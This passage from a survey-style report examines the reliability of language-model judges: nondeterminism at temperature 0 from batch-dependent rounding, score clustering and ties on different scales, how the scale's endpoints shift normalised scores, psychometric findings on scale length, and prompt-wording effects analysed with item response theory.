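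The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model computes a huge number of such sums for every token.

This would do no harm if the order of additions were always the same. But a server processes requests from many users together in batches, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the software chooses the order according to the size of the batch. In a 2025 article quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identify the changing load on the server as the main reason nearly all such services give varying results. The computation may be repeatable for a given batch, but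 *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that the same request can end up in a different batch each time. A judge's score can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at the time.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) identifies batch size as the most common source of this numerical noise and lists the routing inside some models as another. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, and a tiny rounding difference can change which ones. *IsoMoE* (2026) notes that the number and type of chips can also change the output, because different processors round intermediate results differently.

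Most tokens are unaffected. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* reports only sparse differences, concentrated at a few positions, in thousands of texts requested from OpenAI's models with fixed random seeds. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities and found that numerical noise hardly changes those near 0 or 1 but significantly changes those between 0.2 and 0.8. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that at temperature 0, such a change alters the output only if the two most probable tokens have nearly equal probabilities.

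A judge that writes out its reasoning is more likely to change its verdict between runs, because one different word early on can lead to a different argument and conclusion. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 difficult prompts at temperature 0, using eight sets of instructions. A rerun changed the outcome for 18–21% of the prompts when the judge reasoned before its verdict, and for 2–7% when it gave only the verdict. But the verdict-only version also led to ties on 43.5% of the prompts, compared with 18.5% under the default instructions, so some of the gain in repeatability may have come from the judge declining to choose.

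Software can force the additions into a fixed order. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes such a mode for SGLang, a program for running language models. In tests with 50 trials each, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, and the deterministic mode produced one. Deterministic mode is slower, by up to 52% for some models according to *IsoMoE*. People who run the judge themselves can use it, but customers of a commercial service depend on the provider to offer it. A fixed order removes only the repetition error.

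### Newer judges at temperature 0

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) tested four larger or newer judges from Google and Anthropic on three public benchmarks. Each judge ran ten times at temperature 0 with an unchanged model version. Ayyagari counted how often two runs disagree, which gives a higher figure than the flip rate. If one run in ten differs from the rest, the flip rate is 10%, but 9 of the 45 pairs of runs (20%) disagree.

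| Judge | Two runs disagree on a pairwise verdict (Arena-Hard) | Two runs disagree on which model's answer scores higher (MT-bench, first part) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | 14.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 12.15% |

Haiku nearly always gave the same text the same score, even though it ran on the same cloud platform as the others. The true rates at which scores changed could be somewhat higher for all four judges, because the platform may sometimes have returned a stored answer instead of computing a new one.

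The instability is again concentrated in a minority of cases. Gemini changed its verdict at least once in 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. In those comparisons, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, which is close to the 50% expected from coin flips.

Gemini's pointwise scores on MT-bench look much more stable than those in Yagubyan's study. The standard deviation of repeated scores was 0.11 points for the first part of each question and 0.21 for the second part, which Gemini had to judge without seeing the first. But its mean score was 9.58 out of 10, and a judge that gives almost every answer a 9 or 10 has little room to vary. The small standard deviations therefore don't mean Gemini can distinguish differences of a tenth of a point.

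Yorke's judge was much less repeatable than Ayyagari's. With the default instructions, a rerun changed the outcome (a win for either model or a tie) for 21.2% of the prompts. This is probably partly because Yorke's two models were almost level, while Ayyagari compared ten models with an old version of GPT-4, which must have made many of the verdicts easy. Yorke also combined two verdicts for each prompt, one for each order of the answers, and a change in either could alter the outcome. The outcome changed on a rerun for 43.4% of the prompts that were exact ties in a separate run, but for only about 5% of those with the clearest winners.

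Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, varied how close the answers were by comparing sets of six answers from six models of very different ability with sets of six from a single model. Judges were about three times as inconsistent on the answers from a single model, and even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to keep a consistent preference in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. These figures include the effect of swapping the order of the answers as well as random error.

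*ReFigBench* (2026) tested pointwise scores on a finer scale. In three runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored the same attempts to rebuild scientific figures as editable PowerPoint slides. Repeated scores for the same task had a standard deviation of 3.0 to 3.8 points and an intraclass correlation of 0.78 to 0.89. With that much noise, two single scores must differ by roughly 8 to 11 points for the difference to be significant at the 95% level.

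### Repeating a whole set of ratings

The means in *ReFigBench* vary far less between runs than the individual scores do. One setup averaged 77.361, 77.268 and 77.502 in the three runs. These means differ by up to 0.23 points, so the first decimal is uncertain and the other two carry no information.

Means stay steady when changes in opposite directions cancel. Between the first two runs of Yorke's default instructions, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 in favour of one model and 49 in favour of the other, so the overall score on a 0–100 scale moved by only about a point, from 52.8 to 54.0. Someone who needed only the overall comparison could accept that, but someone using the individual verdicts as training data would have had a different label for a fifth of the prompts.

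On some tasks, even the individual scores are stable. *ListQA* (2026) asks models for lists of facts, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, grades the answers. In five runs at temperature 0.7, between 86% and 90% of the 9,045 answers got the same score every time, and no model's mean varied by more than 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1. Checking facts probably leaves a judge less room for interpretation than rating style or helpfulness. Still, the benchmark reports its scores to four decimals, which is slightly too many. Claude Opus 4.6's published score is 0.3460, but its five reruns ranged from 0.3465 to 0.3473.

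Changes in individual verdicts don't always cancel out in the total. *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B* (Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane, 2026) describes the development of a Tamil language model, for which another model, Kimi K3, judged whether replies were usable. At temperature 0, Kimi K3 judged the same file of 100 replies four times and found 57, 46, 49 and 52 usable. Between the first two passes, 13 verdicts changed, all on borderline replies.

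The total fell by 11, so 12 of those verdicts must have changed from usable to unusable and only one the other way. If each change were an independent coin flip, a split that uneven would occur about once in 300 times. Something may have made the judge stricter throughout the second pass. Rating more replies in the same pass doesn't reduce an error that affects the whole pass, and only further passes can reveal it. Kumaresan and colleagues now report the mean of several passes and treat differences of a few replies in 100 as unresolved.

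*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, done for a benchmark that ranks 39 language models for use in German public administration. The judge, GPT-4o mini, scored a sample of 200 items from each task ten times, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed. Repeated scores for the same item had a standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about half a point on a ten-point scale. The 95% intervals for the mean of a whole sample were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide.

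That is narrow compared with the range of the models' summarization scores, which run from 0.46 to 0.78. But with 39 models in that range, neighbours are on average only 0.008 apart. Repeating the ratings can therefore change the order of neighbouring models, even though the judge easily separates the best from the worst. Dalerci and colleagues advise readers to treat the rankings as broad tiers.

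## Which numbers judges use: clustering, ties and the choice of scale

A judge that gives a text the same score every time can still give most texts the same few scores. If a judge scoring from 0 to 100 only uses 75, 85 and 90, it sorts texts into three groups. Researchers have tallied the values judges use and tested how changing the scale affects the scores.

### Round numbers on a 100-point scale

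Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, collected 64,000 scores that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave to news summaries on a scale from 1 to 100. Most of the scores fell between 70 and 100, and the judges rarely gave scores from 1 to 60. They also gave some values far more often than the neighbouring ones. The most common scores were 90 and 95, with smaller peaks at round values such as 70, 75, 80 and 85, while scores like 92 were rare. The models may have learned both patterns from human writing, since people also round their estimates and academic graders seldom go below 60, but Stureborg and colleagues do not establish the cause.

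They then tested which scale brought GPT-4's ratings closest to those of human experts, who had rated 16 summaries of each of 100 articles for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which in its simplest form is the share of pairs of items that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Like the rank correlation, it runs from −1 to 1.

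| Scale | Possible values | Tau, one score at temperature 0 | Tau, mean of ten scores at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 5 | 0.339 | 0.397 |
| 1–5 with the word "weak" or "strong" | 13 | 0.369 | 0.373 |
| 1–5 in steps of a third | 13 | 0.413 | 0.392 |
| 1–10 | 10 | 0.428 | 0.389 |
| 1–100 | 100 | 0.383 | 0.379 |

Going from 5 values to 10 raised tau from 0.339 to 0.428. If there were no ties, that would mean 71% of pairs were in the right order instead of 67%. Going to 100 values lowered tau to 0.383, mostly because agreement on relevance dropped from 0.462 to 0.339. On coherence, though, the 100-point scale had the highest agreement, 0.463.

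The format of the scores matters as well as the number of values. Two of the scales have the same 13 values, since "weak 4" counts as 3.67, but GPT-4 agreed better with the experts when it wrote the score as a number than when it used labels like "weak 4". Averaging ten scores per summary nearly removed the differences between the scales. The 1–5 scale gained the most, because means can fall between its whole numbers. The 1–10 scale lost some agreement, which Stureborg and colleagues think may be due to the higher temperature.

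Judges often score several criteria at once, and averaging those scores can add digits without adding much information. When GPT-4 scored all four criteria in one reply, its scores for coherence and consistency had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the human experts. The model generates the second score with the first already in its context, and the second tends to follow the first. If all four scores nearly always move together, a mean of 7.75 contains little more information than the first score alone.

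### How many values newer judges use

Newer models still round their scores. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B score 15,406 responses to 4,000 prompts. On a scale from 0 to 100, each judge used only 33 to 37 of the 101 values. Multiples of five made up 75% of Nemotron's scores, 96% of Qwen's and 99.6% of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek gave 70% of the responses a score of 85, 75, 45 or 65.

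Counting the values a judge has used at least once overstates how finely it scores, because a value that appears once counts as much as one that appears 3,791 times. Gondara and colleagues therefore calculate the number of equally used levels:

equally used levels = 1 / Σ p(s)²

Here p(s) is the share of texts that get the score s. The sum of the squared shares is the chance that two randomly chosen texts tie. If a judge gives half of all texts an 85, a quarter a 75 and a quarter a 90, the chance of a tie is 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.375, and the judge has the equivalent of 1/0.375 ≈ 2.7 equally used levels.

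The next table gives the range across the three judges for each format. The last two columns are relevant when a program keeps only the best response to each prompt. The reference is an older set of GPT-4 ratings, and a random choice would match it 36% of the time.

| Format | Two random responses tie | Equally used levels | Several responses share the top score | The chosen response is also the reference's best |
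|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 50–58% | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% | 48–51% |
| 1–5 | 24–30% | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% | 48–58% |
| 0–100 | 10–14% | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% | 54–62% |

The 0–100 scale has about twenty times as many values as the 1–5 scale but gives only two to three times as many equally used levels. The top score is still tied on more than 40% of the prompts with two of the judges, and on 40% with the third. The format accounts for 97% of the variation in tie rates and the choice of judge for 0.4%, although part of the format's share is arithmetic, since a scale with two values must produce ties at least half the time.

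A judge can use many levels equally often without being able to distinguish between them, as it would if it picked numbers at random. A fourth format in the study comes close to this. The judge compared all the responses to a prompt in pairs, and software turned the verdicts into an average win probability for each response. This produced the equivalent of 14 to 28 equally used levels, more than any other format, but the chosen response matched the reference only 38–54% of the time. Much of the extra variety came from the order of the responses. Among prompts with four responses, Nemotron's winner was the first in the list 67.5% of the time and DeepSeek's was the last 44.6% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

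Ties also make it harder to compare scales fairly, because different versions of Kendall's tau treat them differently. Suppose the right order of three texts is A, B, C, and a judge accepts A and B but rejects C. It has ordered two of the three pairs correctly and tied the third. Tau-a divides by all three pairs and gives 2/3, or 0.67. Tau-b uses a smaller divisor when there are ties and gives 0.82, even though a program using these verdicts to choose the best text would pick A only half the time. For DeepSeek's scores, tau-b is slightly higher for accept-or-reject verdicts (0.548) than for the 0–100 scale (0.515), but tau-a is much lower (0.222 compared with 0.384). Gondara and colleagues recommend tau-a for checking a judge that selects texts. Common statistical software computes tau-b by default, so published comparisons may make short scales look better than they are.

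Some judges use even fewer values. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded answers from the Thai bar exam on a scale with half points. It gave either a 3.5 or a 7.5 to each of the 15 essays that several graders had in common. Over 150 gradings, its mean was 5.03, although it almost never gave a score near 5. Its written justifications were coherent legal analyses, so it had evidently read the essays closely, but its scores amounted to little more than pass or fail. A reader who saw only the mean would wrongly picture a typical essay of middling quality.

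Where the scores cluster depends on the judge and the task. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several judges scored solutions to research-level maths problems on a scale of 1 to 10. OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models used much of the range, but two Qwen models mostly gave scores near 10. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites studies in which judges mostly gave scores near the middle of the scale and avoided both ends.

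### Ties near the top of the scale

Girrbach and colleagues examined how clustered scores affect choices between two responses. They used 5,000 prompts, each with two responses, one of which GPT-4 had preferred. Twelve judges scored each response on its own, ten times on a five-point scale and ten times on a ten-point scale, all at temperature 0.7.

Judges often gave the same response different scores when they rated it repeatedly. The most consistent judges gave a response its most common score 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent only 40–50% of the time. The scores were also high. On the ten-point scale, the preferred responses often averaged above 8, and Qwen2.5 70B and Selene 70B, a model trained specifically as a judge, gave even the rejected responses averages between 7 and 8. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that most responses look good when the judge has nothing to compare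 them with.

A judge that gives only whole-number scores from 7 to 9 has three scores to choose from, so many texts must tie. It could rank texts perfectly within the same range if it used enough decimals and its errors were small enough.

The study reports "strict" agreement, the share of pairs in which the judge scored GPT-4's preferred response higher, and "lenient" agreement, which also counts ties as correct. Subtracting strict from lenient agreement gives the share of ties, and subtracting lenient agreement from 100% gives the share of pairs in the wrong order. On the five-point scale, Llama 70B had 50.1% strict and 92.6% lenient agreement, so it tied 42.5% of the pairs and reversed 7.4%.

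A longer scale breaks some of these ties, and the same subtraction gives the direction. The table shows the results for four of the judges.

| Judge | Five points: right / tied / wrong | Ten points: right / tied / wrong | Change in right | Change in wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 50.1 / 42.5 / 7.4% | 61.2 / 27.1 / 11.7% | +11.1 | +4.3 |
| Phi-4 14B | 29.4 / 62.2 / 8.4% | 42.7 / 39.7 / 17.6% | +13.3 | +9.2 |
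| Qwen2.5 70B | 35.7 / 51.8 / 12.5% | 38.9 / 44.2 / 16.9% | +3.2 | +4.4 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 16.9 / 69.0 / 14.1% | 34.3 / 33.8 / 31.9% | +17.4 | +17.8 |

Llama 70B had 15.4 percentage points fewer ties on the longer, ten-point scale. About 11 of those points became correct judgments and 4 became incorrect ones. InternLM had half as many ties on the longer scale, but its new judgments were correct no more often than coin tosses would have been. Across all twelve judges, the longer scale added an average of 9.4 percentage points of correct judgments and 8.2 of incorrect ones. If a coin toss had settled every tie, moving to the ten-point scale would have raised accuracy by only about 0.6 points on average and 3.4 points for Llama 70B, and it would have slightly lowered accuracy for five of the twelve judges.

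These are net changes, because the judges scored everything again on the second scale and some pairs that had been in the right order will have become ties or reversed. The ten-point prompt still included the instruction to use an integer from 1 to 5, which may have confused some judges.

A larger comparison by the same team is somewhat more favourable to the longer scale. Seven judges scored pairs from ten datasets, with ties broken at random. All seven had a higher average accuracy on the ten-point scale than on the five-point scale, by 1 to 3 percentage points. But when five of the judges ranked 22 responses to the same prompt, the longer scale changed their rank correlation with GPT-5-mini's ranking by at most 0.04, and one judge's correlation fell.

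### The same answers on thirteen scales

A judge might be expected to give the same answer an equivalent score on any scale, so that a 4 out of 5 becomes an 80 out of 100. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, tested this with 13 scales while keeping the answers, the criteria and the rest of the prompt fixed. Some were common scales such as 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Others had unusual limits, for example 0.3–0.7, −5 to 2 and 0.74–1.48. To compare the scores, the researchers converted each one to its position between the ends of its scale:

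normalised score = 100 × (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

OpenAI's GPT-5-mini wrote the answers and also judged them, at temperature 0. On the other 12 scales, an average of 14.2% of its normalised scores differed by more than 10 points from its score for the same answer on the 0–5 scale, and 5.7% differed by more than 20. Part of this may be ordinary variation between runs, which the comparison doesn't separate from the effect of the scale.

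The number of values on the scale made little difference. Calculated from the study's counts, the share of scores that moved by more than 10 points was 9.6% on the 0–10 scale, 10.7% on 0–100 and 10.2% on 0–1000. The endpoints of the scale mattered more, as the share was 19.4% on 0.3–0.7 and 24.0% on 0.74–1.48.

The kind of task also mattered. When judges had to weigh the quality of writing or check an answer against several instructions, an average of 19.9% of scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 11.8% on tasks with a checkable answer, such as maths and programming. Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts that call for judgment, was an exception. Only 9.9% of its scores moved that much, compared with 14.6% for competition maths problems. GPT-5-mini had given most of its own Arena-Hard answers full marks on the 0–5 scale, with a mean of 97.4 out of 100.

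Kim and colleagues found the mechanism by looking at the raw scores on some especially awkward scales. On the 0–5 scale, GPT-5-mini gave the maximum of 5 in 78.9% of cases. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave the maximum far less often, and in 58.5% of cases it wrote 7.0. A 7.0 on this scale is only 80% of the way from the bottom to the top:

100 × (7.0 − 6.2) / (7.2 − 6.2) = 80

The score probably stood for an excellent answer, but conversion lowered it by 20 points because the judge's favoured number wasn't at the top of the scale. As a result, 81.5% of the scores differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0–100 scale. On a 6–7 scale, the favoured number was again the maximum, and only 16.0% of the scores differed by that much.

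An odd maximum doesn't always cause a problem. On a scale from 1.3 to 2.04, many scores were 2.0, but that is close enough to the maximum to convert to 95 out of 100. On a scale from 3.33 to 4.07, the most common score was the maximum. A preference for round numbers doesn't explain every common score either, because on a scale from 3.7 to 4.7 the most common score was 4.6.

The language of the prompt can make scores more sensitive to the choice of scale. When the scale changed from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48, 28.8% of Arena-Hard scores moved by more than 10 points with English instructions, compared with 53.8% with Korean instructions. The answers being scored were the same English texts in both cases.

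### Stronger judges and a stated maximum

Kim and colleagues also compared 17 judges, but only on the 0–5 and 0.74–1.48 scales and only with science and maths questions with known answers. The table's second column shows how often a judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half.

| Judge | Correct answer scores higher | Scores that move by more than 10 points |
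|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93% | 12.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93% | 16.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 91% | 5.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 90% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89% | 94.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 99.1% |

Stronger judges were mostly more consistent when switched to the unfamiliar scale, but even GPT-5.4 moved one score in eight by more than 10 points. Larger models were not always more consistent, since Qwen3-8B's scores moved less than Qwen3-32B's. Llama-3.1-70B usually scored correct answers above wrong ones, but nearly all its scores moved when the scale changed. A judge can therefore rank answers correctly and still score them inconsistently on an unfamiliar scale.

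Telling the judge what earns the top score helps, but much more on some tasks than others. In one prompt, Kim and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to give the highest score to a fully correct, perfect answer and the lowest to a completely incorrect one. On the 6.2–7.2 scale, this reduced the share of maths scores that differed from the 0–5 result by more than 10 points from 64.8% to 3.2%. The share fell from 93.7% to 28.6% for programming, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% on Arena-Hard. It is much harder to tell when an open-ended answer is perfect than when a maths answer is fully correct, so on open-ended tasks the instruction still leaves it unclear when the judge should give the top score.

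Listing all the permitted values (6.2, 6.3 and so on up to 7.2) had a smaller effect, reducing the share to 25.4% for maths and 93.7% for Arena-Hard. Apparently, the judge had more trouble with what the numbers meant than with which ones it could print.

Although individual scores moved a lot, the order of the models stayed the same. In a further test, GPT-5-mini judged eight models on six of the scales. The ranking on Arena-Hard was identical on all six, with a Kendall's tau of 1.00, even though the models' mean normalised scores were on average 9.8 points lower on the 0.74–1.48 scale than on the 0–5 scale. These models were easy to tell apart, since their means on the 0–5 scale ranged from 42.3 to 96.4 and the two closest were 2 points apart. A change of scale could well reverse the order of models separated by a few tenths of a point. A reader who compared one model's mean from a 0–5 test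 with another's from a 0.74–1.48 test could also see a gap of 10 points that came entirely from the scale.

### Agreement with people on three scales

The human experts in Stureborg's comparison rated each summary only once, on their own scale. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six model judges scored 150 items on the same three scales, 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came from six datasets and covered tasks such as rating how similar two sentences are, how toxic a text is or how good a summary is.

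The researchers compared the mean of the six judges with the mean of the twelve students. They measured agreement with a version of the intraclass correlation that also counts differences in severity as error, so scoring every item too high would lower the agreement even if the ranking were correct. Agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale (0.853), followed by 0–100 (0.840) and 0–10 (0.805).

Li's finding in favor of the 0–5 scale seems to contradict Stureborg and colleagues, whose best scale ran from 1 to 10, but the two studies tested different things. Kendall's tau isn't affected by how harshly a judge scores overall, and it depends strongly on ties. Li's study also let raters use fractions on every scale, so they could give a 3.7 on the 0–5 scale. Its result is therefore about the range of numbers and doesn't show that judges should use only six values.

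For MT-bench conversations, though, agreement was highest on 0–10 (0.570, compared with 0.517 on 0–5), and for sentence similarity it was highest on 0–100. Among the judges, Mistral-7B agreed best with people on 0–100, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did equally well on 0–5 and 0–100. When the researchers repeated the test with two judges at four temperatures, 0–5 came first or tied for first in six of the eight cases.

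Most of these differences are small compared with their uncertainty. A rough calculation gives a standard error of about 0.02 for an intraclass correlation of 0.85 on 150 items, so the gap of 0.013 between 0–5 and 0–100 may be due to chance. Each dataset contributed only 25 items, which gives a standard error of about 0.15 for a correlation near 0.5, far more than the difference between the scales on MT-bench. Comparisons between scales are somewhat more precise than these standard errors imply, because the same items appear on each scale. The evidence against 0–10 is stronger than the evidence for 0–5 over 0–100.

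In a separate test of the judges alone, Li and colleagues converted each judge's scores on the three scales to a common range and measured how well they agreed. Averaged over the judges, the agreement was 0.958 for moral choices but only 0.740 for MT-bench, where the judges assessed open-ended answers. This fits the results of Kim and colleagues.

### How many categories people can use

Psychologists have argued for about a century about how many points a rating scale should have. *How continuous is continuous enough?* (Yang, Sung and Chou, 2026) describes two camps. Early studies by Symonds and Bendig found that reliability rose as the number of categories increased from two to seven and then levelled off, and several later studies agreed. But Champney and Marshall found clear gains up to 12 categories and smaller ones up to about 30, and other researchers have argued that a continuous line,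 on which people can mark any position, is best.

van Bebber, Wigman and colleagues (2019), in *Searching for the optimal number of response alternatives for the distress scale*, summarise a classic review by Cox, who described the choice as a trade-off between signal and noise. A finer scale lets people express more differences, but if they can't use the extra categories consistently, it adds error. Cox concluded that no single number suits every purpose, that two or three categories are too few, and that more than nine bring no benefit.

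Yang and colleagues think some of the disagreement comes from how the data were analysed. Many older studies cut continuous answers into categories before analysing them, which makes continuous scales look less reliable than they are. In their experiment, 3,434 school students answered a questionnaire about career interests in one of ten formats. Gains in reliability became much smaller after seven or eight categories, but the 101-point and continuous formats were still the most reliable. *Psychometric benefits of self-chosen rating scales over given rating scales* also found gains beyond seven categories, with reliabilities of 0.64–0.67 for four categories and 0.72–0.82 for eleven.

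The formula for rounding error helps explain why the gains shrink. Take a judge whose standard error of measurement is 0.6 points on a ten-point scale before rounding, and texts whose real quality has a standard deviation of 1.5. The rounding adds a variance of step² / 12 to the error:

| Step on the ten-point scale | Roughly equivalent scale | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Five values | 0.76 |
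| 1 | Ten values | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0–100 in multiples of five | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 0–100 in single points | 0.86 |

Going from five values to ten raises the reliability by 0.07, and going from ten to twenty adds only 0.02. Beyond that, finer steps hardly help because most of the remaining error is the judge's own. Finer steps would keep helping for longer with a more precise judge than with a noisier one.

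By this calculation, judges lose very little by scoring in multiples of five on a 0–100 scale. They lose more by leaving most of those multiples unused, as DeepSeek did when it put 70% of the responses on four scores.

The comparison with people has limits. A long scale can tire or confuse people, while a judge's effort hardly depends on its length. In most of these studies, people also answered many questions about themselves, and the researchers combined the answers into one result. A judge usually gives one overall score to a text somebody else wrote.

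One finding about people does apply to judges that crowd their scores near the top. Clinicians usually merge the three highest of the five answers in the distress questionnaire that van Bebber and colleagues studied. Merging them barely changed how well the total predicted other measures (by less than 0.02), but it made the questionnaire less precise for people with medium or high distress. Similarly, a judge that gives every decent text a 9 may separate good texts from bad ones as well as a judge that spreads its scores out, and lose only the differences among the good ones, which are often what readers of a leaderboard or ranking care about.

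### What a longer scale buys

A longer scale produces fewer ties, and the first extra values help the most. With DeepSeek as the judge, Gondara and colleagues found that the chosen response matched the reference's best in 50.5% of cases with accept-or-reject verdicts, 58.2% with a 1–5 scale and 60.7% with a 0–100 scale. But Nemotron, the weakest of their judges, barely improved when the scale went from two values to five (48.1% to 48.3%), and reached 53.7% only with the 0–100 scale. So a weaker judge doesn't always need a shorter scale, and testing several lengths is worthwhile.

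A researcher can run such a test with a small set of human preferences. They score the same pairs on both scales, then count how many more pairs the longer scale orders correctly and how many more it orders incorrectly. If the two increases are about equal, as for InternLM, the extra digits are noise and the shorter scale is the better choice.

How much ties matter depends on how the scores are used. When a program must keep one of several responses, an extra digit helps if it breaks ties correctly more than half the time. When the program selects many texts, the benefit may disappear. Gondara and colleagues trained small models on the responses that DeepSeek had scored highest. Different scoring formats selected largely different responses, but the resulting models performed about equally well. Models trained on accept-or-reject selections did worse than those trained on selections from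 the 1–5 scale in all 12 comparisons, but the differences were usually too small to rule out chance.

A longer scale helps least when many scores are averaged, because rounding errors largely cancel. The exception is when nearly all the texts get the same score, but then a longer scale helps only if the judge uses the extra values. Means from different scales shouldn't appear in the same table, even after conversion to a common range, because the conversion can't correct for judges favouring some numbers over others.

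For a single score read on its own, a scale with more than about ten or twenty values adds almost nothing with the judges tested so far. An author who receives an 86 out of 100 may wonder what would have made it an 88, but a judge like DeepSeek, which gave multiples of five 99.6% of the time, hardly ever gave an 88.

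## Changes in prompt wording and descriptions of score levels

Besides choosing the scale, a prompt's author decides how to phrase the criteria, whether to describe each score, and in what order to list the descriptions. If a judge gives the same text a 7 under one wording and an 8 under an equally good one, the difference is measurement error, as it would be if the score had changed on a rerun of the same prompt.

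### An error that repeated runs can't reveal

When a judge rates a text repeatedly with one prompt, any effect of the wording is present in every score. This effect is therefore part of the steady error, and a researcher can only detect it by trying another wording.

Suppose that on a five-point scale, random variation between runs of the same prompt and differences in wording each add an error with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Averaging ten runs of one prompt reduces the first error to 0.13 points, so the mean looks precise, but the wording error is unchanged and the total is still √(0.4² + 0.13²) = 0.42 points. Averaging one run of each of ten wordings reduces both errors, and the total falls to 0.18 points.

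Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, measured both kinds of change for seven judges at temperature 0. They kept the descriptions in a rubric but reversed the numbers, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent", and then subtracted the new scores from 6 to convert them back. The table shows how often five of the judges gave a news summary the same score as before.

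| Judge | Same score on a rerun | Same score with numbers reversed | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 77.9% | 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.2% | 70.5% | 8 |

Reversing the numbers changed 19% of Gemma's scores, and 38% on a ten-point scale for MT-bench. Across all judges and five datasets, agreement fell by more than two percentage points in 30 of 35 cases. Gemma's scores hardly ever changed on reruns, so someone who tested only reruns would choose it.

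Rankings of the systems that wrote the texts changed less than individual scores did. For news summaries, the rankings from the two versions of the rubric had a Kendall's tau of 0.82 to 0.96. On BiGGen Bench, a collection of responses with a separate rubric for each task, five judges each ranked the systems the same way with both versions, but GPT-4o-mini's two rankings had a tau of only 0.29.

Reversing the scale so that 1 is the best score is a harsh test, because few real rubrics do this. Ordinary edits are milder, and a model from exam theory helps describe their effects.

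### How wording can move the boundaries between scores

Item response theory separates how able a student is from how hard the exam questions are. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) apply the theory's graded response model to language model judges, treating the text being scored as the student and each version of the prompt as an exam question.

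The model starts from a hidden quality θ for each text, measured in standard deviations from the average text. All versions of the prompt share this value. When the judge reads the text with version p of the prompt, it forms an impression Z, which is the hidden quality plus noise:

Z = θ + noise

The spread of the noise is proportional to 1/α, where α is the prompt version's discrimination. A version with a higher α has less noise, so it separates good texts from bad ones more reliably.

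Cut points then divide the range of impressions into bands, one for each score, and each version of the prompt has its own cut points. Here is an invented example for a five-point scale:

| Cut point between | Original prompt | Reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| 2 and 3 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 and 5 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

If the impression is 0.5 with both prompts, the text gets a 4 with the original and a 3 with the reworded one, because the rewording has raised the minimum impression needed for a 4.

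With noise, the cut points determine probabilities. If β is the cut point below score k, and the noise follows a logistic curve (which closely resembles the usual bell curve), the probability of a score of at least k is:

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β)))

With θ = 0.5 and α = 4, the probability of at least a 4 is 60% for the original prompt and 40% for the reworded one. Subtracting the probability of a 5 leaves 54% and 36% for exactly a 4. Over many texts of this quality, the mean score would be 3.64 with the original prompt and 3.41 with the reworded one, so averaging over texts doesn't remove the difference.

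Software estimates the hidden qualities, discriminations and cut points together from the observed scores. The estimated θ is quality as measured by that judge, so it includes any bias that all versions of the prompt share.

### What small edits did to seven judges

Choi and colleagues made three altered versions of each prompt. One had typos in five words, one had three extra line breaks, and one had five words replaced with synonyms, such as "assess" for "evaluate". Seven judges from the Gemini, GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Llama 4 families then rated news summaries, chat replies and AI-generated or edited images at temperature 0.

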